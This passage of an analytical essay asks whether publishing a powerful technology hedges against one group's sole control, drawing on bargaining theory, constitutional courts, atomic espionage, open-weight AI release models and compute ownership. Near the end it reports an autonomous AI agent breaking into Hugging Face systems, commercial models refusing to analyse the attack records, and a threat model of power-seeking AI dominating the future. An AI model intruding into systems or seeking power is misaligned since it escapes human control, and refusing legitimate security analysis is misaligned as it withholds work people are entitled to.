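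The Pluralists' parliament would have 70 Pluralist delegates and 30 Scholars. If each side votes for its own sole control, the vote is worth 0.73 to the Pluralist delegates and 0.37 to the Scholars. With square-root returns, publication is worth 0.80 to the Pluralist delegates and 0.67 to the Scholars, so both sides would rather agree on it beforehand than risk the vote. As with Nash's bargaining rule, they can reach this result without measuring their values on a common scale.

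The delegates could also make moral trades, but that is harder when they have only one decision to make, as they do here. The parliament doesn't require comparing the views' stakes, but it does need rules for bargaining and voting, and different rules can lead to different decisions.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars among the causes that different moral theories recommend, roughly in proportion to their confidence in each theory. They offer a bargaining theory to justify this practice because they think earlier accounts of moral uncertainty did not support it.

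Unlike a donor, who chooses who receives each gift, a publisher cannot control who uses a design. If the Pluralists think the Scholars may be right, they could keep the machine secret and leave the Scholars some of the land. Publishing would also give power to people whose values the Pluralists consider almost certainly wrong. It is a better hedge against moral error when the Pluralists cannot tell in advance who has the right values, or do not trust themselves, once in sole control, to keep a promise to the Scholars.

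### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how far power should spread if nobody knows who has the right values. It considers a future in which AI has made vast resources in space available. It calls the people with a real say over that future "powerholders" and treats them as a random selection from humanity.

The model has three main types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values, by which Forethought means those the model's author would endorse after reflection. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing societies. "Rivals" also want as much of the universe as possible, but for something incompatible, such as leaving it untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", who are much more common, would be satisfied with a good life in our galaxy. Forethought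 assumes that the correct values are linear.

An auction then divides space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby resources and leave the distant ones, which make up nearly everything, to the other two types. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth on average, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

**Share of value = B ÷ (R + B)**

Three bodhisattvas and one rival would achieve 75%. If neither type is present, the distant resources go unused and the value is close to zero. A small group of powerholders will therefore probably achieve almost nothing, and each person added makes it more likely that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once both types are likely to be present, adding people makes the result more predictable but no longer improves the average.

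Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. A destroyer might, for example, start a wasteful race to seize as much of space as possible. The table shows the average share of value if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
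| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Almost 0% |

In this model, spreading power does harm only if destroyers exist, and the number of powerholders at which it starts to do harm depends on how common destroyers are. Forethought guesses that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Averaged over that range, adding powerholders increases the value until there are about 10,000, then reduces it. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone, since others would probably see the danger and prevent it, so it gives this part of the model less weight.

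Having more people can also help fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person cares 1,000 times as much about their own project as about a shared one. Nobody would fund the shared project on their own. But if 1,000 people contribute, each gives up one unit of their own project for 1,000 units of the shared one, which they value equally, so any additional contributor makes the deal worthwhile. Forethought thinks such deals could need anywhere from a few people to about a million, so adding people could keep helping until there are about a million.

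Powerholders may also improve one another's values by arguing. A dictator can surround himself with people who agree with him, but equals are harder to ignore. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100. It might take more people, perhaps 10,000, before someone with enough power is likely to look for rare moral insights.

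Forethought combines these effects and estimates that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000 to 1,000,000. It concludes that small groups seizing power with AI's help are a more important danger than milder concentration, such as growing wealth inequality. The author suspects that the true optimum is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of bad people to win it. They also assume linear values, while diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

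Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses: the chance that a person is strongly committed to doing good (0.1% to 50%), reflects in the right way (10% to 50%) and starts from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. At one in four, a few dozen powerholders would be plenty. If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas no longer make much difference.

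The model also gives people no reason to share power if they are confident that they are bodhisattvas. In the table, spreading power never achieves more than half of the possible value on average. Someone who is 80% sure that they have the right values and would act on them can expect 80% of the possible value by ruling alone. The table assumes that only one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, so such confidence would need remarkable evidence, but many would-be rulers are this confident without it.

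The number of machines is a poor measure of moral diversity. A few dozen independent owners might be enough to prevent sole control, but in the table a few dozen powerholders achieve almost nothing for the Pluralists. One town with a machine might give thousands of people who disagree with one another a real say.

Powerholders who resemble each other count for less than they do in Forethought's model. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the world's population, but admits that a group that seized power together, such as colleagues at an AI company, would be much more alike. Having more powerholders does not always solve this. A million powerholders split into 1,000 sects, with identical values within each sect, would add no more diversity than 1,000 individuals. In the version of the model without destroyers, the average share of value would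 then be 9% instead of 50%.

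## Two precedents: constitutional courts and atomic secrets

Politicians who write a new constitution have a choice like the Pluralists'. Whoever wins the election that soon follows will govern under their rules. They can give the government a free hand and hope to win, or create a court that can overrule any government, including their own. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had a more dangerous choice, because some of them feared what one country might do with a monopoly on it.

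### Courts as insurance for likely losers

Judicial review is the power of a court to strike down laws that violate the constitution. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg calls it a form of insurance for politicians who may lose office. They should want judicial review if their chance of losing, multiplied by the average harm they would suffer from losing, exceeds the harm from having judges who may not do what they intended. A court is also cheaper than other protections, such as a second house of parliament.

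Suppose that governing without a court is worth 1 to a party and being in opposition is worth 0, and that a court takes 0.2 from the governing party and gives it to the opposition. A party with a 30% chance of winning then expects 0.38 with a court, up from 0.30 without one. Its opponent, with a 70% chance, expects 0.62, down from 0.70. If both have linear values, only the underdog wants the court.

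A constitution puts the same limits on every winner, whereas an ordinary insurer would charge the underdog more because it is more likely to make a claim. The underdog therefore gets favorable terms, so Ginsburg can argue that even parties that don't mind risk may want a court. The court gives the underdog more than its chance of winning would, and a group with linear values needs that kind of gain before a hedge is worthwhile.

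The favourite may also agree if it has diminishing returns to power. With square-root returns, the court raises the favourite's expected value from 0.70 to about 0.76. Ginsburg gives the example of a party that would rather govern for one year for certain than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four years.

French history fits the theory. Charles de Gaulle was confident of winning elections, and the constitution he introduced in 1958 let only a few government bodies bring cases to the Constitutional Council. The Council could review laws only before they took effect. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, also gave minority groups in parliament the right to bring cases, so his party could use the Council after it lost power.

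### What the tests found

Another theory holds that politicians create independent courts to make their promises believable. Ginsburg points out that the two theories lead to opposite predictions about countries with one dominant party. If courts exist to make promises believable, smaller parties should demand a strong court because they fear the dominant party. If courts are insurance, the dominant party should prefer a weak court because it expects to govern.

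Ginsburg tested this on 18 post-communist countries that adopted constitutional courts. He measured party strength as the gap in seat share between the two largest parties or blocs, usually in the first election after the constitution. He ran separate regressions to see whether this gap predicted the number of judges, the length of their terms and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases. He expected larger courts, longer terms and wider access to make review more accurate and independent.

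All three relationships went in the direction the insurance theory predicts, but only the one with court size was statistically significant. An index combining the three features also gave a significant result. In Ginsburg's data, a 10-percentage-point larger lead is associated with about one fewer judge, and party strength explains about a quarter of the variation in court size.

This is modest support, because the sample is small and elections held after a constitution are an imperfect guide to what its drafters expected. The number of judges is also weak evidence of whether a government obeys them. Contrary to the prediction, Armenia gave its judges life terms even though it had a dominant party.

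Larger studies have reached a different conclusion. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, by Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It finds substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of judicial review, and no general evidence that countries adopt it because of ideas, federalism or international norms.

*The Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* (2023) examines 172 countries from 1947 to 2019 and finds no statistically significant effect of party strength in its main analysis. When adoption is dated from the constitution's text instead of the court's opening, the effect is significant but the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. Legal tradition and outside advice predict adoption much better. Common-law countries were 83% less likely to create a specialised constitutional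 court. Countries that received help from the Venice Commission, a European body that promotes such courts, were about 20 times as likely to create one.

The two studies address partly different questions. A country can get the same insurance by letting its ordinary courts review laws, as the United States does, and the later study's main analysis doesn't count this as adoption. Still, its results are a good reason to doubt that fear of losing office explains most of the world's constitutional courts.

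Politicians who fear losing can also use courts against their opponents. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013), which covers 97 democracies, finds that stronger political competition went with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. A single ruling can close an opposition newspaper or remove a party's leader from the ballot, and this does more damage where parties are weak. The study's finding depends heavily on whether countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan count as democracies. But *Judges and Politicians* makes a similar argument about regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, where weak governments have the most use for obedient judges.

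In *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, Epperly and Zeng (2024) extend the insurance model to include how bad it is to lose as well as how likely. They estimate this severity from how many of a country's former leaders were imprisoned, exiled or killed by their successors. By 1970 this had happened to over 60% of Venezuela's post-war leaders and to none of India's. In democracies between 1960 and 2006, courts were more independent where the combination of electoral competition and past punishment was greater. That combination resembles the term (1 − p)e in the formula for holding back, which multiplies the chance of losing by enmity.

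Courts may also become independent without politicians wanting a hedge. Boston et al. (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, argue that an ineffective legislature leaves decisions to judges and cannot easily restrain them. Political competition and independent courts could then appear together even if nobody had planned for defeat.

### Binding a successor by other means

Governments can protect their policies without a court. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo studies governments that make their policies difficult for anyone to change, for example by giving an agency independence from ministers. This also prevents the government from adjusting its own policies later. A group that seldom wins elections has the strongest reason to accept that limit, because it will spend most of its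 time in opposition, while a group that expects to return to office often would rather stay free to change policy.

Debt can also restrain a successor. *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989), by the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, describes a conservative government that expects its successor to spend more. If it borrows and cuts taxes, it can leave the successor with debt to repay and less money for new programmes. The government may therefore run a larger deficit than it would if it expected to stay in power.

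Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990) considers parties that want to spend money on different things. Suppose one party cares only about defence, the other cares only about welfare, and the defence party has a 30% chance of re-election. If the defence party borrows a pound now, it can spend all of it on defence, but a pound left for the next government has only a 30% chance of going to defence. The party will therefore borrow too much, especially if the parties disagree strongly or it is unlikely to be re-elected.

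Debt works as a hedge only if the next government repays it, and a government that could default without losing lenders' trust would not repay. Levinson (2011) asks how a political community can make lasting commitments, such as repaying its debts or refraining from war. He notes that people usually point to courts and other stable institutions, but that this doesn't explain why the powerful continue to obey those institutions.

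The political scientist Matthew Stephenson (2003) argues in *When the Devil Turns …* that risk-averse parties competing repeatedly for power let an independent court restrain whoever is in power, because each may be out of power later. A winner that tore up the rules would remove a protection it might soon need. This explanation applies only to a winner that could lose again. If the Unifiers gained permanent sole control, they would never need the court's protection and so would not have this reason to obey it.

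Hungary shows how a large electoral victory can weaken this kind of protection. In Ginsburg's account, no party dominated Hungarian politics after communism, and the country created a powerful constitutional court that the public could easily use. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, later won the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Human Rights Watch says Fidesz used this majority to take control of key public institutions, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*.

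After 16 years in power, Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza. András Baka, a former head of Hungary's supreme court, told a news agency that Orbán's party, Fidesz, had appointed officials so that its system would survive an electoral defeat. But Tisza had won a two-thirds majority. That summer, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that removed the president and set a retirement age for constitutional judges, Lidovky.cz reported in *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*. The age limit forced out four of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges, including its president, whom many regarded as Orbán's ally.

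The amendment also strengthened the court by restoring its power to review budget laws. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika* reports that Amnesty International objected that a single party chose the first replacement judge, as had happened under Orbán. Ginsburg warned in 2002 that a court is poor insurance if one side can appoint all its judges. Tisza and Fidesz disagree about which of them damaged Hungarian democracy, but both found that a two-thirds majority could undo an opponent's precautions.

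### Bohr, Hall and Fuchs

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the wartime Allies to agree on controls before any of them used an atomic bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr thought that other countries would learn to build the bomb and that an arms race would leave everyone less safe. He warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

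Bohr suggested telling the Soviet Union that the project existed and inviting it to discuss international control, without handing over the design. He thought an early approach could build trust, whereas Stalin would take a finished bomb as a threat. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 and ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

In June 1950, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb, Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations. He called for an open world in which people could freely learn about conditions and technical developments in every country. This openness would let countries check that others were keeping their agreements, so his proposal was closer to inspection than to spreading the technology.

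Theodore Hall went much further than Bohr. In October 1944, as a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, he contacted Soviet intelligence. He later gave it information about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. The public learned of his role only in the 1990s, when the US government released Soviet messages that its codebreakers had read.

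In a statement for Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book *Bombshell* (1997), Hall said he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. At first he had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. He admitted that he had been too sure of himself and wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but still thought he had been broadly right.

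By his own account, Hall was hedging. He wanted to prevent one country from having the weapon alone, so he helped to arm a government he had misjudged. But he gave this account more than 50 years later, when it was the most flattering explanation available, and it doesn't show how much he sympathised with the Soviet Union in 1944.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviets more detailed information than Hall did. He began spying in 1941, four years before the United States had a bomb. In his January 1950 confession, he said he had been completely confident in Soviet policy and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. He had hoped to take part one day in the new world the Soviets would build, but he later disapproved of much that they did.

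Fuchs was helping the side he wanted to win, so he would have had the same reason to help the Soviets even if ten other countries had already owned the bomb. Hall's stated reason would have disappeared in that case. Both men gave the Soviets the same kind of information, so nobody could have told their motives apart by looking at what they handed over.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, and that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spies had saved them at least 18 months.

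Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb for their first test, but they had also worked on a design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951. The country's shortage of uranium was another major constraint, and having a bomb design could not fix it. Some of the most useful information was public from August 1945, because the destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

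If these estimates are right, the American monopoly would have ended anyway, and the spies only made it end sooner. Hall's hedge could therefore only have helped by preventing something the United States would otherwise have done between 1949 and about 1952. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the country would have used those years to impose permanent rule on the world, and that Hall considered this nine-tenths as bad as a nuclear disaster. Ending the monopoly early would then have been worthwhile only if it added less than about 1.8 percentage points to the risk of disaster.

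Hall could not have known this in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Someone who believed him would have expected a much longer monopoly and had a stronger reason to end it. It is fairer to judge Hall's decision by estimates like his than by the date historians now give.

The American monopoly on the bomb also fell short of sole control. For the first two years after the war, the United States had a few dozen bombs at most, while the Soviet army occupied half of Europe. The Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though only the Americans had atomic weapons. The United States could not have stopped the Soviet bomb program without starting a major war. Its restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence of how it would have behaved with sole control.

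Ending the monopoly may also have done harm. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Stalin had other reasons, such as the communist victory in China, so the war might have happened without the bomb.

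### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. He reasoned that states start wars when they expect to win with tolerable losses. Leaders can easily misjudge how a conventional war would go, but they don't need a precise forecast to see that a nuclear war would be ruinous. Even a small nuclear force can therefore deter a much stronger enemy, as long as some of it would survive an attack.

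Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in a book-length debate with Waltz, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). He argued that military organisations, rather than perfectly rational states, look after the weapons, and that these organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and sometimes hide their mistakes. He and Waltz disagreed about whether new nuclear states would meet three conditions for stable deterrence.

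| Condition | Why Waltz expected states to meet it | Why Sagan doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks a rival that is still building its force | An attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon | Officers often favour striking early, as some American generals did in the 1950s |
| Some weapons would survive an attack | A state needs only a few, which it can hide or move | The US Air Force kept bombers at vulnerable bases until civilian analysts pressed it to change |
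| Nobody uses a weapon by accident or without permission | Owners have every reason to be careful, and small forces are easier to control | Complicated systems fail in ways their designers don't foresee |

One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

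New nuclear states may have less money and time to make their weapons safe. Sagan cites a UN inspector's judgement that the bomb Iraq was designing before the 1991 Gulf War might have gone off if a rifle bullet had hit it.

Waltz could answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, and that fear of disaster makes people correct such errors. This is more convincing about leaders than about alarm systems, because fear can deter a leader from choosing to attack, but nobody chooses to wire an alarm wrongly. The spread of nuclear weapons could therefore make deliberate wars less likely and accidental ones more likely, in which case Waltz and Sagan would both be partly right. The total risk depends on which effect is larger.

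Waltz's case also depends on who receives the weapons. He wrote about states, which have cities to lose and which an enemy can usually identify and punish. He preferred the weapons to spread slowly, because new owners and their neighbours need time to adjust. Publishing a bomb design to every household would meet neither condition.

### Why survival does not settle the question

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is evidence against the most alarming estimates of the danger, but it cannot show that sharing the secret was wise, because a foolish bet can still win. Even if the spread of nuclear weapons had carried a 20% risk of destroying civilisation, civilisation would probably have survived.

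Suppose the risk of nuclear disaster has been 1% a year since the first Soviet test. The chance of surviving the 77 years to 2026 would be about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate, so someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now put about a one-in-three chance on the higher one.

Survival may be even weaker evidence than this suggests. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no historians, so every historian would look back on a world that survived, no matter how dangerous it had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change the calculation. This problem also matters less for nuclear wars that would leave many survivors to study them.

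Near-accidents provide more evidence than a count of years without a war, because they show where safeguards failed and how many remained. But they are hard to interpret. The events at Volk Field show both that a bear could start a chain of errors and that one officer could stop it. Secrecy makes interpretation harder, since the public may never hear about the worst cases.

Even with a precise estimate of the danger, judging Hall's gamble would require knowing what would have happened if the American monopoly had lasted longer. It might have ended peacefully a year or two later, led to an attack on the Soviet Union, or helped Bohr's supporters negotiate international control. Nobody can observe these alternatives, and both sides of the argument can cite the actual Cold War, which had many near-accidents but no nuclear war.

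### Revising a court and recalling a secret

Later politicians can correct mistakes in a court's design by widening access to it, as Giscard d'Estaing did, or by changing how they choose its judges. But this makes the court a weaker hedge when the party relying on it needs it most, because a rival who wins by a large enough margin can change the court too.

Nobody can take back a secret after disclosing it. Hall came to think he had been wrong about the Soviet state, but by then he could not undo the disclosure. A hedge made this way is safe from later changes of mind, since no American government could restore the monopoly by repealing a law. Anyone who discloses a secret also gives up the chance to wait and learn more before deciding.

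Some consequences of disclosure are easier to reverse than the disclosure itself. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, although its engineers still knew how to make them. Governments can watch for bomb-making because it requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. The Pluralists would have no such material to watch for if anyone could build their machine from ordinary parts.

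The two hedges also differ in who takes part in the decision. Constitution-writers bargain openly with their opponents, and the court they create restrains all of them. Hall decided alone, at 19, to change the risks facing everyone in the world. Even if his estimates had been perfect, nobody had authorised him to act on them.

A court suits rivals who expect to take turns in power and would both suffer if the rules collapsed. Disclosure can work against a rival who would ignore every rule, because it gives other people the means to resist. The Pluralists have reason to consider disclosure only if they expect the Unifiers to ignore every rule, and if the people who receive the design could use it.

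## Whether spreading the technology spreads power

The calculations so far assume that nobody gains sole control once everyone has the design. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.9, publishing was worth 0.55 to the Pluralists if it caused no disaster, while secrecy was worth 0.37 and Unifier rule 0.1. If there is a 20% chance that the Unifiers take sole control anyway, the value of publishing falls to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the highest acceptable disaster risk falls from 33% to about 20%. If the chance is 40%, publishing is worth 0.37, the same as secrecy, and the Pluralists should accept no added risk of disaster.

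Publication could fail to prevent sole control for three reasons. The Unifiers receive the design too, and may gain more from it than anyone else. The towns and clubs may lack the money, skill or materials to build the machine. Whoever builds one first may disable the others before their owners can protect them.

### Who gains most from a release

People gain little from a release if they would soon have had the technology anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this idea to model the release of AI systems that people can use either to attack or to protect. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may want such a system for attacks, while defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, want it for protection. If the developer withholds it, both groups look for a substitute. They might steal the system, buy access through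 a middleman, train their own or use a foreign one.

Each group has an acquisition rate, and its average wait for a substitute is 1 divided by that rate. At Commey's starting values, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. A group with several independent routes to a substitute adds their rates together. The chance that a group still has nothing after t years is e^(−rate × t), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Immediate release closes that gap:

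**Capability that release adds after t years = usefulness × e^(−rate × t)**

After one year of restriction, adversaries would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Release raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more.

Commey also adds up how long each group can expect to have access under restriction, giving later years less weight. A group's fraction of the possible access time is its acquisition rate divided by the sum of that rate and the discount rate. This fraction rises with the acquisition rate, so restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of the possible access time and defenders get 67%.

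The result reverses when adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If their rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, then after a year of restriction adversaries would have only an 18% chance of holding a substitute, against 78% for defenders. Release then adds 0.82 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.22 to the defenders', so adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much. Adversaries can also gain more when they are faster, if the model is more useful to them. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Release adds 0.68 for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders.

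The Pluralists can treat the Unifiers as the adversaries and the towns as the defenders. If the Unifiers are a few months from finishing their own machine, publication saves them a few months and gives the towns something they might never have built. If the Unifiers are ten years behind, publication mainly helps the Unifiers. The hedge therefore works best against a close rival, which is also the rival the Pluralists have most reason to fear. But by the same reasoning, publication gives the most to people who could not have got the machine any other way, including careless and malicious ones.

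### Four ways to release a model

Commey uses these rates to compare four policies. Each policy's score is the benefit to users, minus the harm attackers do, minus a one-off loss for lasting damage, such as that from copies nobody can recall. The harm grows at an increasing rate as the attackers' advantage over defenders widens. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs and counted how often each policy scored highest, then repeated the test with wider input ranges.

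| Policy | Who gets the model | Best in the reference ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first period | Selected defenders, and later everyone | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Approved users, on the developer's terms | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

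These percentages are shares of the input combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities, and the inputs are illustrative guesses. Safeguarded open weights won in 43.6% of the combinations, but widening the input ranges cut their lead over controlled access from 25 percentage points to about one. At Commey's starting values, a defender-first period of 1.72 years narrowly beats safeguarded open weights.

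The results also depend heavily on benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, which matter little to someone who only wants to prevent a rival's rule. Controlled access wins 31.5% of the time when these benefits are in the lowest quarter of their range and 6.5% when they are in the highest. The adversaries' speed matters less. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the time against the slowest adversaries and 12.9% against the fastest. The success of open weights in this model is therefore not strong support for spreading a technology only as a hedge against a rival.

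The model also leaves out most of what a hedger fears. It counts the danger that somebody captures a controlled system for political ends only as part of a one-off loss, which Commey initially sets at zero. Across the values Commey tried for that loss, the share of the time that controlled access wins falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. Permanent rule by one group could be a far larger loss than any Commey tried.

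The Pluralists could give the design to friendly towns a year before everybody else, but this defender-first period would protect the towns only if they finished before the Unifiers found a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put a model to use, while adversaries need three months to find another. A one-year head start then gives defenders an 11% chance of being ready first. Even a permanent head start would barely raise that chance, which never exceeds one in nine.

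### What a copy needs before it is useful

Economists call two goods complements when each makes the other more useful. A car needs fuel, and a published AI model needs computers and people who know how to run it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who want to give a released model new abilities need expertise and computing power.

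In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. As Commey points out, people who are free to download a model may still lack the equipment to run it.

Suppose influence after publication depends on factories. The Unifiers own 60% of them, the Pluralists 15%, and towns that the Pluralists dislike only mildly, with an enmity of 0.2, own the other 25%. Publishing is then worth 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.41 to the Pluralists, only slightly more than the 0.37 they get from secrecy. The highest acceptable disaster risk is about 10%. Everyone has the design, but publishing it has mostly strengthened the group with the most factories.

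Speed matters as well as quantity. Commey tested what happens when defenders and adversaries receive a model on the same day but need different amounts of time to put it to use. With the other inputs at their starting values, releasing the model to everyone immediately with safeguards beat giving defenders early access only when defenders were quicker to use it than adversaries. A rival with trained staff and idle computers could therefore gain a lead from a release that gives everyone access at the same time.

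Some of the things needed to use a technology become cheaper. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI systems of the day within a year. A household with such a card can therefore run something close to last year's best model. Whether that protects the household depends on what the owners of this year's best model can do.

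Even a weaker copy can help when the owner of a better model refuses to. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the material looked like hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey warns that one incident is not enough to tell how often this happens. Safeguards caused these refusals, but the Unifiers could just as easily refuse to serve a Pluralist if they owned the only machine.

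Control can also shift to the people who make copies usable. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on ordinary computers. Independent contributors wrote about 65% of the accepted changes in its first months but only about 30% by 2026, as chip makers and other companies took over more of the work. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models at home lets more people take part but moves control to hardware makers and distributors. This is a milder problem than a shortage of factories, because the code is public and a rival group of programmers could continue from a copy, though they would still need chips to run it.

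### Who holds the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures are approximate because they leave out some owners and convert different chips to a common unit, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022.

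The companies that build the most advanced models do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing power in use (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
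| SpaceXAI | 0.62 |

The uncertainty is large, and Google DeepMind could well have been ahead of OpenAI. Even so, these developers clearly have far more computing power than everyone else. If each of the 64 processors recommended for Kimi K3 were equal to one H100, OpenAI would have enough computing power for about 27,000 installations of the model. OpenAI could therefore run thousands of copies at once, while a town might have only one to ask for help.

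OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so their position resembles supervised access to a technology. Their suppliers could cut them off, at least once their contracts allowed it. This limits what either company could do alone, but it also means there are fewer independent parties than AI developers.

Epoch AI notes that the leading developers use only part of the world's computing power and leave a lot of it to others, although their share may grow much larger within a few years. Having five large owners is also some comfort to someone who fears a single company, because none of them has sole control if they would resist one another.

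Someone who fears a government has less reason to feel reassured, because all five companies are American. If the US government could direct them all, they would count as one party. Governments can also control chips more easily than copies of a model. Commey observes that US limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. China cannot recall copies that people abroad have downloaded. A government that wants to keep power concentrated can still restrict chips after a model has been released.

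### When a small lead is enough

One party could still take over by acting first, even if everyone had the design and the parts. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superhuman AI system, rather than several, will dominate the future, which they call the polarity problem. They write about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but timing matters in the same way for human groups whose machines can disable one another.

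The outcome depends on three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. Lag is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's. The leader ends up alone if:

**Attack time < lag + defence time**

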